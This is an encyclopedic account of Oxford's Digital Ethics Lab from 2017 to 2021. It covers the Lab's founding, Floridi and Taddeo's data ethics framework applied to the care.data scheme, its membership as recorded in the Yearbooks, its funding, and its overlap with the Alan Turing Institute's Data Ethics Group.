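# The Oxford Digital Ethics Lab: founding, structure and membership

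## How the Lab was founded in 2017 and what it set out to do

The Digital Ethics Lab (DELab) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the moral problems digital technology creates. It was part of the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the university's department for the study of the internet and society, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi directed it from its launch on 17 May 2017. Its members wanted governments and companies to use what they wrote, and they covered almost every digital subject, from privacy to robotics and cyber conflict.

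Oxford had founded the OII in 2001, after Andrew Graham, the Master-Elect of Balliol College, and the member of parliament Derek Wyatt argued for a centre to study the changes that digital networks were causing. The technology pioneer and philanthropist Dame Stephanie Shirley gave the main founding gift, according to the institute's *Our History*, and the Higher Education Funding Council for England matched it. The department worked across disciplines from the start.

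Floridi, born in Rome in 1964, studied philosophical logic at the University of Warwick and taught at Oxford from 1990. He wrote on the history of scepticism and, from the late 1990s, on the internet and computing. His main work is a set of four books on what he calls the philosophy of information, two of which, *The Philosophy of Information* and *The Ethics of Information*, had appeared by the end of 2013. *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to a national assessment of research in 2021, summarises his position. On this view, people receive data from reality and make information out of it, much as a cook makes a dish out of ingredients. The information depends heavily on the data but is not a picture of it. Knowledge is therefore something people design, and philosophy is "conceptual design", a phrase that reappeared in the Lab's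 launch announcement.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi*, Floridi took up the institute's chair in the philosophy and ethics of information in May 2013, though the university's case study dates his employment from 2 September of that year. He was the institute's Director of Research from April 2014 to December 2016, leaving the post about five months before the Lab opened. He also chaired a European Commission expert group on the social effects of information technology from 2012, co-chaired a Cabinet Office working group on ethics in data science, and sat on Google's advisory board on the "right to be forgotten".

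### The paper behind the Lab

Much of the Lab's programme was in print six months before the Lab was founded. *What is Data Ethics?* (Floridi and Taddeo, 2016) introduced a special issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* with fourteen contributions. Mariarosaria Taddeo was Floridi's colleague at the OII and later edited the Lab's Yearbook series with him.

The contributions came out of a workshop, and accounts differ on where and when it took place. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII)'s press release, *What is data ethics?* (2016), places it at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, in London. Floridi and Taddeo themselves place it at the University of Oxford in December 2015. The OII's call for papers, *Alan Turing Institute Workshop on “The Ethics of Data Science”* (2015), lists the OII as the venue and 30 November 2015 as the date,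 and its programme, *The Ethics of Data Science* (2015), gives the same date. The Turing Institute funded the workshop as part of planning its own research, which probably explains the press release's error about the venue.

Thirteen people spoke at the workshop, including speakers from law schools, a business school, the Royal Statistical Society and the Cabinet Office. The organisers feared what they called a "double bottleneck", in which ethical mistakes could stop the science by turning the public against a data project or by pushing legislators into bad law. Eleven weeks before the workshop, the call for papers had already divided the subject into the ethics of data, of algorithms and of practices, although the press release presents the paper's findings as the workshop's product.

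Floridi and Taddeo define data ethics as a branch of ethics that "studies and evaluates moral problems related to data", algorithms and corresponding practices, in order to find and support morally good solutions. They use these terms broadly. Data covers everything from generation and recording to sharing and use; algorithms include AI, artificial agents and robots; and practices include programming, hacking and professional codes.

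The ethics of data covers questions about large datasets, including whether linking records can re-identify individuals and whether a group can be harmed once its type is identifiable, even if no single member is. It also covers trust and transparency. Floridi and Taddeo remark that calls for transparency seldom make clear what an organisation should disclose, or to whom. The ethics of algorithms covers the responsibility of designers and data scientists for consequences they did not foresee, the auditing of algorithms, and outcomes such as discrimination. The ethics of practices covers the duties and liabilities of the people and organisations in charge of data. Its central issues are consent, users' privacy and secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the original one.

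Floridi and Taddeo put all this into one framework partly because of a method that Floridi took from computer science. A *level of abstraction* is a choice of which features of a thing to examine for a given purpose. An engineer studying a car's aerodynamics looks at its shape and weight, while a customer who cares about its appearance looks at the colour. Floridi and Taddeo describe the history of their field as a series of such choices. In the 1960s writers on computer ethics focused on the professional duties of the people who built and used computers, in the 1980s on the computer itself, and after 2000 on information. Data was to be the next level, since it can drive an action without becoming information that anybody reads. They conclude that labels such as "robo-ethics" are misplaced, because the ethical problems come from what the hardware does with software and data. They also grant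 that the step from information to data is "probably more semantic than conceptual", and a later critic took up this concession.

The problems also overlap. An inquiry into privacy soon raises questions of consent and professional responsibility, and an audit of an algorithm raises questions about the duties of the people who designed and adopted it. Floridi and Taddeo therefore treat the three headings as axes of a space and each moral problem as a point with three values. They call the framework a *macroethics* because it has to cover the whole space consistently and inclusively, instead of answering each problem separately.

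Floridi and Taddeo's three axes, unlike those in mathematics, have no scale, so nobody could work out a problem's three values or use them to compare two problems. The image works better as a reminder that somebody who has dealt with a problem under one heading has probably not finished with it.

They also had a practical concern, similar to the workshop's bottleneck. They thought data science had to avoid both public rejection and legal prohibition. They cited care.data as an example of rejection. For prohibition, they pointed to what they saw as overly rigid amendments to the EU's draft data protection regulation, associated with the European Parliament's civil liberties committee.

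### Patient records on the three axes

Care.data was a scheme to copy the records of family doctors (GPs) in England into a central database. Floridi and Taddeo mention it in half a sentence, and Taddeo's slides for the Lab, *Digital Ethics to Shape Digital Innovation*, list it as a case of "too little ethics". Neither source analyses it along the three axes, but the scheme is documented well enough to do so.

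A 2012 law required GPs to upload their patients' records. Under a scheme called care.data, the National Health Service (NHS) would link these records with its other data and use them for research, audit and planning. Patients could opt out. Ford, Kazempour and colleagues (2020) studied 162 articles from 2013 and 2014 in *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data*. The NHS announced the scheme in a leaflet to every household in January 2014. In a survey of 1,400 people, only 23% remembered getting the leaflet and 45% did not understand the scheme. In another survey, of 600 GPs, 80% felt they did not know enough about it. The government postponed care.data in February 2014. In *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015), NHS England said it had not yet collected any data from GPs. The scheme ended on 6 July 2016 after a critical review of data security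 in the health service, as Digital Health reported in *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016).

The main data problem was re-identification. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) point out in *The social licence for research* that the body in charge of the database had itself acknowledged a small risk of re-identification for people with rare diseases. The leaflet explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks. GPs told reporters that they could not promise patients that their records would stay anonymous or would not be sold on.

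Of the axes, algorithms featured least in the dispute and were hardly discussed. The database body's medical director planned to link the data, compute risk profiles and send them back to GPs, who would adapt their care. Had that happened, someone would have had to check the profiles for error and bias, and decide who was responsible when a profile misjudged a patient. None of the five themes that Ford and colleagues drew from the coverage concerns the calculations, perhaps because the scheme stalled before any were made.

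In terms of practices, GPs had two conflicting duties. The 2012 law required them to hand over the records, but they understood the common law duty of confidence to allow this only if patients knew about the scheme and their right to refuse. Some doctors opted out all their patients, and the deputy chair of a national GPs' committee warned them that this would break the law. In a poll of 427 GPs, 19% backed the opt-out system and 75% wanted an opt-in one.

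The case for a macroethics becomes concrete with opt-in consent, an apparently obvious repair whose possible harms a committee could miss if it looked at consent alone. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian, 2016), from the same special issue, gathers the evidence on how requiring consent affects research with medical records. In one review, about half of the patients agreed. Across 17 studies, those who agreed differed from those who refused in age, sex, race, education, income and health, but in no predictable direction. When the cancer registry in Hamburg began to require consent, registrations fell by 70%. Other scholars think the resulting bias is small and mostly correctable, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues dispute at some length. If they are right, a stricter consent rule would bring improvement on the axis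 of practices but do damage on the other two, because the records would no longer represent the population and the risk profiles would be distorted as a result.

The framework does not determine what should be done. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would drop the consent requirement for minimal-risk research. They appeal to a duty of easy rescue, which holds that people who can do others great good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Carter and colleagues focus on trust. They argue that the scheme had legal authority but lacked a "social licence", the public's acceptance that the activity is legitimate, partly because the opt-out was so hard to learn about and use. A reader could plot both arguments on the three axes and still not know which should carry more weight.

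### The launch

The Oxford Internet Institute (2017) announced the Lab in a press release on the day it opened. The Lab was to tackle the ethical challenges of digital innovation, strengthen such innovation "as a force for good", and avoid or reduce its harm. Its larger aim was to help design a better information society that would be "open, pluralistic, tolerant, equitable, and just". The first three adjectives are in the 2016 paper. The press release added "equitable" and "just", which set a higher standard, because a society can be open and tolerant while its benefits go mostly to a few.

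The department then listed the Lab's 23 subjects in nearly alphabetical order, from automation to virtual or augmented reality. The list includes technologies such as robotics, sectors such as e-commerce and e-health, values such as privacy, and practices such as surveillance, without ranking them by priority. The announcement names no member apart from Floridi and gives no first project or timetable, so it shows little beyond the Lab's ambitions.

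Floridi said in the release that ethical mistakes were becoming costlier and more visible, and that the effects of a poor policy might be hard to reverse, especially once people had lost trust. He added that technology "can and must help solve social and environmental problems". He invited interested parties from all sectors and countries to work with the Lab, which would provide "independent research, advice, solutions, and strategic options".

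Lab members Öhman and Watson (2019) explained the mission more fully in their introduction to *The 2018 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*, the first annual volume of members' work. They saw "translational" as the key word in the mission. Translational medicine turns discoveries in biology into therapies. Translational ethics similarly turns analyses of autonomy, dignity or justice into guidelines for designing and using technology, moving "from the whiteboard of academia to the desk of policy making".

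This translation required several kinds of expertise. According to Öhman and Watson, the Lab drew on anthropology, science and technology studies, economics, formal logic and computer science. They add that it had worked "since the very beginning" with non-academic partners, whom they do not name, and whose expertise helped turn analysis into usable guidance. Öhman and Watson wrote as insiders, so their account is good evidence of how members saw the mission but weaker evidence of how the Lab worked from day to day.

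The volume fits the description fairly well. It has chapters on the mathematics behind data science, crime committed with AI, the publication of laws, the deterrence of cyberattacks and what happens to people's data when they die. Throughout, Öhman and Watson draw ethical conclusions from how technologies are designed. They compare a bayonet, which was made for killing even if it may have some good uses, with a Swiss army knife, a set of handy tools that somebody might misuse. They argue that technologies tend toward good or harmful uses because of how people design them, so ethicists should be involved before the design is finished.

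By 2019 the field was also being called digital ethics, the name Öhman and Watson use when they quote the 2016 definition word for word. In the second chapter of the same Yearbook, Floridi, Taddeo and Corinne Cath widened the definition, adding information alongside data, and infrastructures and standards alongside practices. They also shifted the level of abstraction again, from data to "the digital". The older paper had narrowed the focus to data, which it treated as constant while technologies change. The new definition again included the surrounding environment and the businesses and governments that run it. This suits a group with 23 subjects better, but makes it harder to say what digital ethics leaves out.

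### What the mission committed the Lab to, and what it left open

The mission was less neutral than its wording. In both the paper and the announcement, digital innovation goes ahead and ethics helps it go well. Legal prohibition appears as one of two hazards to avoid. Floridi and Taddeo qualify this, since they object to too much protection of individual rights "in the wrong contexts". Even so, a researcher who concluded that nobody should build a certain system at all would have found little support in the mission statement.

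The Lab had also promised to be both useful and independent, and these aims can conflict. Advice is useful when it reaches companies and ministries, and a group that wants them to listen has some reason to stay on good terms with them. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile of Floridi lists Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Tencent among the funders of his research, along with public bodies. This funding proves nothing about any particular piece of advice, but it does mean that the announcement needed to define "independent", which it did not do.

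The largest gap is in how to handle conflicting values. Öhman and Watson write that digital ethics assesses "trade-offs between conflicting values to inform policy decisions", but they don't rank those values or propose a way to rank them. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because doctors mostly agree on what counts as a patient getting better, and a trial can show whether a therapy works. With care.data, confidentiality conflicted with research that might save lives, and the parties disagreed about what a good result would have been.

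Floridi and Taddeo offer one possible tiebreaker, which is that social acceptability or, better still, "social preferability" should guide any data project that affects human life. They do not say whose preferences count, or how to learn them beforehand. Carter and colleagues show how badly planners can misjudge those preferences. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences argued that the public would accept freer research use of medical records than cautious NHS bodies allowed, and the planners of care.data likewise assumed that most patients would be content to share. Within weeks of the publicity campaign, opposition was strong enough to halt the scheme. Social preferability is of limited help to policymakers if they can learn what the public prefers only after they have publicised a project.

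Like the Lab, other writers left open how to balance conflicting duties. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call this a complex general question beyond the scope of their article. The statistician David Hand, in *Aspects of Data Ethics in a Changing World* (2018), quotes Floridi and Taddeo with approval on the balance between risk and benefit, and observes that no absolute authority exists to settle such matters and that simple answers will often be impossible. Ballantyne's *Where is the human in the data?* (2018) does not reply to Floridi and Taddeo directly and starts instead from the variety of data's uses. She argues that data now enters so many parts of life that "there is no one-size-fits-all framework", and offers seven values for responsible use. Her position is closer to theirs than it looks, because a macroethics that does not rank conflicting duties also leaves the decision to judgment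 in the particular case.

Some readers liked the breadth. Data Smart Schools' *What is data ethics?* (2019) contrasts the macroethical approach with recent criticism that data ethics was too narrow in its application. According to the university's case study, Floridi also supplied the definition used by a government body, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The university was seeking credit for his influence, but the claim is specific and easy to check.

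Gry Hasselbalch, a Danish researcher and the founder of an organisation that campaigns on data ethics, published the most searching response. In *Making sense of data ethics*, Hasselbalch (2019) disputes the concession that the move from information to data was mainly semantic, arguing that companies and public institutions with large stores of data had gained power over the people whom the data describe. She argues that data ethics should make that power visible and help to redistribute it, and that no definition of the field is "neutral of values and politics".

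She is right that the three axes leave a gap. The ethics of practices covers what the people in charge of data owe to everyone else, but not whether they should be in charge. Many of the GPs who turned against care.data did not object to research on patient records. They distrusted what the government would do with the database, and a better professional code for data scientists would not have reassured them.

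## Who worked at the Lab and how it was organised, 2017 to 2021

Floridi directed the Lab and Taddeo was his deputy. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) dates Floridi's directorship from May 2017 to June 2021. They worked with postdoctoral researchers, research associates, doctoral (DPhil) students and some students from the OII's master's course.

Taddeo was probably the Lab's deputy director both before and after her promotion from research fellow to senior research fellow in January 2020. Saïd Business School's *Mariarosaria Taddeo* calls her deputy director and a research fellow, her rank from October 2017 until the promotion. Cyber Security Oxford's *Mariarosaria Taddeo* calls her deputy director and a senior research fellow. The Oxford Internet Institute also used the deputy director title to advertise one of her talks, in *Internet Freedom*. None of these pages gives a starting date.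 The institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo* lists six positions she has held there since January 2016, but not the deputy directorship, although the institute lists the directorship among Floridi's positions.

Beyond these two titles, the Lab had little visible structure. Neither the institute's member profiles nor the published descriptions of the Yearbooks mention a separate budget, a governing board or a procedure for joining. Staff held their posts at the OII and students enrolled there, so belonging to the Lab seems to have meant working with Floridi and Taddeo. Öhman and Watson thank their colleagues for "cheerful lab meetings", so the group did meet. There is no membership list, so the Yearbook is the best evidence of who belonged.

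### The Yearbooks as a record of membership

Springer published four volumes under the Lab's name. Floridi and Taddeo edited the series, and a different pair of colleagues edited each book. Öhman and Watson edited the first, and Burr and Milano (2020) edited the second, *The 2019 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*. Cowls and Morley (2021) edited the 2020 yearbook, and Mökander and Ziosi (2022) edited the 2021 yearbook. Most of these editors were doctoral students, and Silvia Milano was a postdoctoral researcher.

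| Volume | Editors | First published | Chapters | Explicit claim that all contributors were members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Öhman and Watson | October 2019 | 12 | Yes |
| 2019 | Burr and Milano | January 2020 | 9 | No |
| 2020 | Cowls and Morley | October 2021 | 14 | No |
| 2021 | Mökander and Ziosi | November 2022 | 16 | Yes |

The evidence for the Lab's membership in 2018 is good. Öhman and Watson write that the book collects contributions "from the members of the DELab", and the publisher also describes it this way. The ten contributors were Luciano Floridi, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Carl Öhman, David Watson, Corinne Cath, Patrick Allo, Andrew Turner, Thomas King, Josh Cowls and Václav Janeček. Every chapter after the first two has a single author, and the subjects differ so much that the book reads more like ten people's separate work than a joint research programme. Turner recommended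 that ethnographers use the software platform GitHub to watch a project develop. Watson used microeconomic theory to look for waste in the funding of very large scientific projects. Allo argued that data science had taken its ideas of good evidence from mathematics and statistics without examining them.

The 2019 volume is less certain evidence of who worked at the Lab. Christopher Burr and Milano both gave the Lab as their affiliation, but Springer credited the book to "leading research groups in digital ethics", so some contributors may have come from elsewhere. A library catalogue entry lists 14 chapters with their authors, whereas Springer counts nine chapters. Several subjects in Springer's summary, including automatic prayer bots and the use of data in the asylum process, match none of the 14 titles, so the entry probably records an early plan for the book.

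The editors' plan included six of the 2018 authors (Floridi, Taddeo, Watson, Cath, Öhman and Cowls). It also had seven new names, who were the two editors themselves, along with Nikita Aggarwal, Tony Hart, Nigel Crook, Paul Galwas and Paul Timmers. Allo, Turner, King and Janeček were absent. That is a large change for two volumes published less than four months apart, but the plan doesn't show whether the four had left the Lab or had no chapter to offer.

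Springer advertised Cowls and Morley's 2020 volume as a collection of research "done at the DELab" that students and colleagues could now easily find in one place. It mixed older and newer work. One chapter, on crime committed with AI, has the same title as a paper that King, Aggarwal, Taddeo and Floridi had circulated in 2018. Another follows up earlier work by Öhman and Watson on dead people's social media accounts. A third covers ethical guidelines for digital contact tracing during the pandemic. The volume is therefore a better guide to what the Lab had produced since 2018 than to who belonged to it in 2020.

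For Mökander and Ziosi's 2021 volume, the publisher returned to the stronger claim that the contributors "are all members of the Digital Ethics Lab". The present tense is hard to reconcile with the OII's dates, because the book appeared more than a year after the end date the OII gives for Floridi's directorship. The subjects had also changed considerably, with chapters on privacy in China, legal liability for AI, the power of app stores and an Australian law on payments to news publishers. The book's description attributes this change to a shift in the field from "soft ethics" to "hard governance", meaning from voluntary principles towards rules and ways of enforcing them.

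### Six careers at the Lab

Taddeo arrived at the OII as a researcher in January 2016, sixteen months before the Lab's launch. She had worked on information warfare at the University of Hertfordshire and on cybersecurity at Warwick. She became a research fellow in October 2017 and an associate professor in January 2020. She studied the ethics of cyber conflict and, increasingly, of AI in defence. In the 2018 Yearbook she argued that deterrence theories made for conventional war have limits when governments apply them to cyberattacks. She came closer than most members to achieving the Lab's aim of bringing ethics to policymakers. The OII records that she represented the United Kingdom on a NATO team on operational ethics from 2018 to 2020 and joined an ethics panel at the Ministry of Defence in 2021.

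Josh Cowls was a master's student in the department in 2012 and 2013 and then a research assistant there until August 2015. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Josh Cowls*, he returned as a research associate in July 2017, two months after the Lab's launch. He began a DPhil in October 2018, remained an employee until November 2019 and finished the DPhil in July 2023. He studied democratic decision-making and the ethics of AI. His chapter in the 2018 Yearbook sorts threats to online privacy by whether they arise when an organisation collects data, analyses the data or uses the results. He thought each of these stages needed its own regulation.

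Jessica Morley had been a civil servant at the Department of Health and Social Care and then at NHSX, the health service's digital unit, according to a short profile titled *Jessica Morley*. She took the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) master's course from October 2018 to August 2020 and was a DPhil student under Floridi from October 2020 to December 2023, funded by Wellcome. The OII's *Jess Morley* is one of the few profiles to call someone a "member" of the Lab. She studied what helps or hinders the use of data and AI in healthcare, including technical obstacles and the kind of cultural and regulatory obstacles that had caused care.data to fail a few years earlier.

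Jakob Mökander researched auditing. Many organisations had published ethical principles for AI, and he wanted to turn these into verifiable criteria for how organisations design or deploy automated systems. An undated profile by the Oxford Internet Institute describes him as a second-year DPhil student under Floridi, on a studentship fully funded by the drug company AstraZeneca. He had trained as an engineer in Sweden, taken an Oxford master's degree and worked on industrial research projects in New Delhi. The volume he edited with Marta Ziosi contains two chapters on ethics auditing, one drawing lessons from the audit of computer systems and the other from business ethics.

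Huw Roberts's case shows how loose membership could be. The Oxford Internet Institute's page *Huw Roberts* lists him as a master's student from October 2018 to August 2020 and a DPhil student from October 2022, with no position in between. In 2021, when he was neither staff nor a student at the department, he published three papers with Floridi, Taddeo and Cowls. That November, the Institute introduced him as an alumnus on a blog post he had written with Floridi comparing European and American AI policy. He studied the governance of AI, especially in China, and before his doctorate he also worked for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and for the Tony Blair Institute.

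Andreas Tsamados finished his master's degree at the OII in 2020. His thesis was about how vulnerable government consultation websites are to "Sybil" attacks, in which one person pretends to be many. He showed how language models such as GPT-2 could flood a consultation with fake opinions. The Grand Union DTP, a partnership that trains doctoral students in the social sciences, lists him in its 2021 cohort (*Andreas Tsamados*). Oxford's academic year starts in October, so his doctorate probably began after Floridi's directorship ended, though he was already writing with the group. His doctorate is about how people can keep control of AI used to attack and defend computer networks.

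### Students and senior staff as co-authors

All of these six people except Mökander wrote "The ethics of algorithms: key problems and solutions" with Floridi and Aggarwal. It appeared in a 2022 issue of the journal *AI & Society*. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Josh Cowls*, lists the authors as Tsamados, Aggarwal, Cowls, Morley, Roberts, Taddeo and Floridi, the director. Tsamados was first author although he had only recently finished his master's degree.

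The same bibliography suggests that this became a habit. Floridi is the first author of the two papers he wrote with Cowls that appeared in 2018 and 2020. He is the last author of the nine that appeared between 2021 and 2024, and Taddeo is listed just before him on eight of them. In many fields, the first author did most of the work and the last is the senior person who supervised it. If the group followed that convention, its younger members were leading the work by the time the Lab officially ended. The order of names cannot confirm this, and journals often publish papers months after they are finished.

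These papers also differ from the single-author chapters of the 2018 Yearbook. Having seven authors suits the ethics of algorithms, which ranges from law to health and security, but it means readers cannot tell who was responsible for which argument.

### Who paid

No accounts for the Lab show how it was funded. Floridi's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute includes an "integrity statement", which lists eleven sources of money for his own research over "the past five years". Several are public or academic, including a British research council for engineering and physical sciences, two European Commission programmes, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford's own John Fell Fund. Five are companies: Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and Tencent.

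The statement gives no sums, projects or date, so it does not show how much of the director's research the companies paid for, or whether any given grant supported a Lab project. The five years may also have begun before the Lab opened. The director's grants very likely supported some of the Lab's work, but the evidence is not enough to call the listed companies "the Lab's funders".

Other members had their own funding. AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's studentship and Wellcome for Morley's doctorate. Grand Union DTP lists fellowships for Tsamados from Google and from the Vodafone Institute, a think tank that the telecoms company set up. In each case the money went to a named person for a specific subject. This is consistent with the Lab having no visible budget, but it means outsiders cannot measure how much the Lab depended on business.

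The Lab's promise of independence was probably hardest to keep on the power of companies that hold data, which Hasselbalch wanted data ethics to expose. A funder's power is an awkward subject for the people it funds. Even if no company asks for anything, a researcher who hopes for a second grant may choose a more comfortable question without noticing.

Floridi's statement is a partial answer. He disclosed his funders, who included public bodies as well as competing companies, and described his outside advisory work as unpaid. But some of that work was for companies that appear among his funders. He sat on Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and Facebook's Working Group on Digital Ethics. The same profile also lists him on the advisory board of Tencent's Internet and Society Institute. Working unpaid removes one motive for being lenient towards a company, but the working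 relationship remains.

Members' publications are a better test of whether funding restricted what they wrote. The 2021 Yearbook has a chapter on the "duopolistic dominance" of app stores, a market split between Google and Apple, and another on the Australian news law, aimed at Google and Facebook. Members could evidently write about regulating companies that had funded their director. Judging whether they wrote as freely as they would have without the money would require comparing their conclusions with those of researchers who had no such funding.

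### Who got the credit

The integrity statement also lists more than twenty advisory roles, which Floridi presents as his own, with bodies ranging from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority to the Vatican. Oxford's 2021 case study likewise credited him by name for the government body's definition of data ethics. The rules of the national assessment encouraged this, since universities had to name the staff behind the research and give their employment dates, and the form had no obvious place for an informal group inside a department.

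Some of the influence, like the later papers, may well have come from joint work. Other members also held outside roles as individuals, such as Taddeo's at NATO. Cowls, then a student, sat on the ethics committee of Digital Catapult's Machine Intelligence Garage, a British programme for AI start-ups, and Floridi lists the same committee among his appointments. An organisation could therefore get the Lab's advice by appointing one of its members, without an agreement with the Lab itself.

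## The overlap with the Alan Turing Institute's Data Ethics Group

On 17 January 2017, four months before the Lab's launch, the Alan Turing Institute announced the members of a new Data Ethics Group, with Floridi as chair. Floridi reported in *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group* (2017) that the Group would drive the Institute's research agenda in data ethics and advise people across the Institute on good practice. It also planned public events and workshops, with open calls for outsiders to take part.

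The Institute had been working towards this since at least 2015, when it paid for a workshop to plan its own research. Floridi and Taddeo's paper came out of that workshop. *Data Ethics Group* (2017), a blog post that copies the Institute's description of the Group, mentions a related Royal Society and British Academy project on data governance. Floridi was also a member of that project's working group.

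It is not entirely clear when Floridi became chair. *Luciano Floridi has/had a position (Chair, Data Ethics)*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of influential people's connections, reproduces a career history in which he held the post from January 2016. But in the announcement a year later, he calls the Group "newly established". The earlier date is probably a mistake, unless he counted a year of preparation.

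### The first members

The Group had five members besides Floridi. Jonathan Cave was a senior fellow in economics at Warwick and the economist on the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee. Jennifer Davis worked in Cambridge's law faculty and its centre for intellectual property and information law. Phyllis Illari was a senior lecturer in philosophy in the science and technology studies department at University College London. Charles Raab worked on politics and international relations at Edinburgh, where Burkhard Schafer was a professor of computational legal theory.

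According to The Conversation, five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and a research council created the Institute in 2015. All six members of the Group came from these universities, with at least one from each. That could be chance, but it looks more like a decision to give each university a seat. If so, Oxford would have had a place in the Group even without Floridi.

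According to the announcement, the group would include specialists in "big data and algorithms" as well as in ethics, law and social science. Judging by the posts they held, the members were mostly philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, and Schafer was the closest to computing. The Lab, which drew on computer science and formal logic, had a wider range of skills within a single department than the group had.

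Floridi was the only one of the six from the OII, so the two bodies initially had one member in common. Judging by the Lab's publications, the other five did not become involved with it later. None of them is among the ten contributors to the 2018 Yearbook.

### Cowls at the Turing Institute

Josh Cowls went the other way, from the Lab into the Group. The Oxford Internet Institute describes him as a member of the Data Ethics Group, a research associate in data ethics at the Turing and a Turing doctoral student. It does not say when he joined the Group, but he began his doctorate in October 2018, so the description must date from that autumn or later.

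Cowls worked in the Turing's public policy programme, where he helped government bodies put principles of digital ethics into practice. He also took part in the Institute's work with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on how organisations should explain decisions made with algorithms. This work was very close to the Lab's own aim of translating ethics for policymakers, and an outsider would have had trouble distinguishing what he did for each body.

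Digital Catapult listed Floridi, who chaired its ethics committee's steering board, under the University of Oxford, and Cowls, who sat on the committee's working group, under the Alan Turing Institute. A reader of the list would have taken them for experts from separate institutions, although both belonged to the Lab.

Cowls also convened the Turing's Ethics Advisory Group, which looked at individual research projects, whereas the Data Ethics Group was supposed to advise on good practice in general. Turing Data Stories, whose contributors write worked examples of what people can learn from open data, drafted an application to the Ethics Advisory Group. The draft, *Turing Ethics Advisory Group practice application form*, first states whether the Institute leads the research and whether the applicant is in charge of it, then sets out the project's purpose.

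The UK Statistics Authority's *Annex A Landscape Review Table* (2021), a survey of who offered help with data ethics, lists the two groups separately. It describes the Ethics Advisory Group as the Turing's ethics committee and puts the Data Ethics Group under "other", with online seminars and masterclasses. The Advisory Group probably had more effect on researchers' week-to-week work, and a doctoral student from the Lab convened it.

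### Taddeo's fellowships

Taddeo had ties to the Institute but apparently not to the Group. She listed both the Lab and the Institute as her affiliations on her slides of March 2018, and by May 2020 she was a Turing Fellow. That month the Institute appointed her its Dstl Ethics Fellow. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, funded the post jointly with the Institute's defence and security programme.

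According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020), Taddeo was to lead a two-year project on data science and AI in national security and defence. She would study how people can trust such systems, who is morally responsible for what an autonomous system does, and when a government may justifiably use one. She would also write guidelines for the "smooth transition" of the technology from research into use. The project had the same slant as the Lab's mission statement. It allowed for the conclusion that some uses are wrong, but its practical product was guidance for putting systems into service.

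Taddeo's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute lists the fellowship as running from 2021 to 2025, but the appointment was public in May 2020 and the project was supposed to last two years. The most likely explanation is a late start followed by an extension.

Taddeo probably never joined the Data Ethics Group. She was not among its first members, and the OII's accounts of her Turing posts do not mention the Group, although its profiles of Floridi and Cowls do. The omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because her profile also omits her deputy directorship of the Lab, which she certainly held. A later list of the Group's members would show whether she joined.

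### The two bodies compared

| | Digital Ethics Lab | Data Ethics Group |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford | Alan Turing Institute, London |
| Purpose | Research on the ethics of digital innovation, and advice for governments and companies | The Institute's research agenda in data ethics, and advice on good practice within the Institute |
| Leader | Floridi, May 2017 to June 2021 | Floridi from January 2017, later David Leslie |
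| Members | Mostly OII staff and students | Six academics from five universities at first; later also Cowls |
| Output | Yearbooks, joint papers and policy advice | Workshops, public events and internal advice, as planned in 2017 |

The Lab's members published books under its name, so readers can judge their work. The Group's main tasks were to set an agenda and advise colleagues, which produces much less published work. The Group may have had a large influence on the Institute or hardly any.

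Floridi and Cowls belonged to both the Lab and the Group, and Taddeo belonged to the Lab while holding fellowships at the Institute. When ministers appointed Floridi to the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2018, the UK Government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* listed him as both director of the Lab and chair of the Group. Adrian Weller, the Turing's programme director for AI, joined the same board.

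The OII was also linked to the Turing independently of the Lab. Helen Margetts, an OII professor, directed the Turing's public policy programme, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*. Cowls worked in that programme, as did Leslie, who succeeded Floridi as chair. In January 2017, Floridi recommended two Turing lectures as an introduction to the subject, one by himself and one by Margetts. Some of the apparent overlap between the Lab and the Group came from the OII and the Turing sharing staff.

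Floridi names the Alan Turing Institute among the funders of his research. The Institute also helped to pay for Taddeo's defence project and presumably supported Cowls, whom it counted as a research associate and a doctoral student. Like the members' other funding, this support went to individuals, and there is no evidence that the Institute funded the Lab itself.

Floridi's case is still a little awkward because he chaired the group responsible for the Institute's research agenda in data ethics, which influences which projects seem worth funding, and at some point the Institute funded his own research. There is no sign that the Group awarded grants or that he had a say in his own funding, and national institutes often depend on the same few experts for both advice and research. But the Institute could have removed the doubt by publishing who approved the money.

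Oxford was one of the Institute's founders, so the university and the Institute had a formal tie. Neither the announcements nor the members' profiles mention any agreement between the Lab and the Group. They probably didn't need one, since the same man led both.

### Leslie's succession and the Group's later years

Secondary sources usually say that Floridi's chairmanship ended in 2020, and the available evidence is consistent with that. The University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Luciano Floridi* lists him as chair and mentions his seat on the ethics board for the NHS Covid-19 app, so it dates from 2020 or later. However, pages like this are often out of date. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile of Floridi still describes him as the Group's chair, even though it also announces his move to Yale in July 2023.

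The technology festival CogX has introduced both men as chair on undated speaker pages. CogX's *Luciano Floridi* lists a 2019 book among his recent work. CogX's *David Leslie* gives Leslie's post at the time as ethics fellow in the Turing's public policy programme. The order of the two chairs is clear enough, but the month of the handover is not, and 2020 remains a reasonable estimate.

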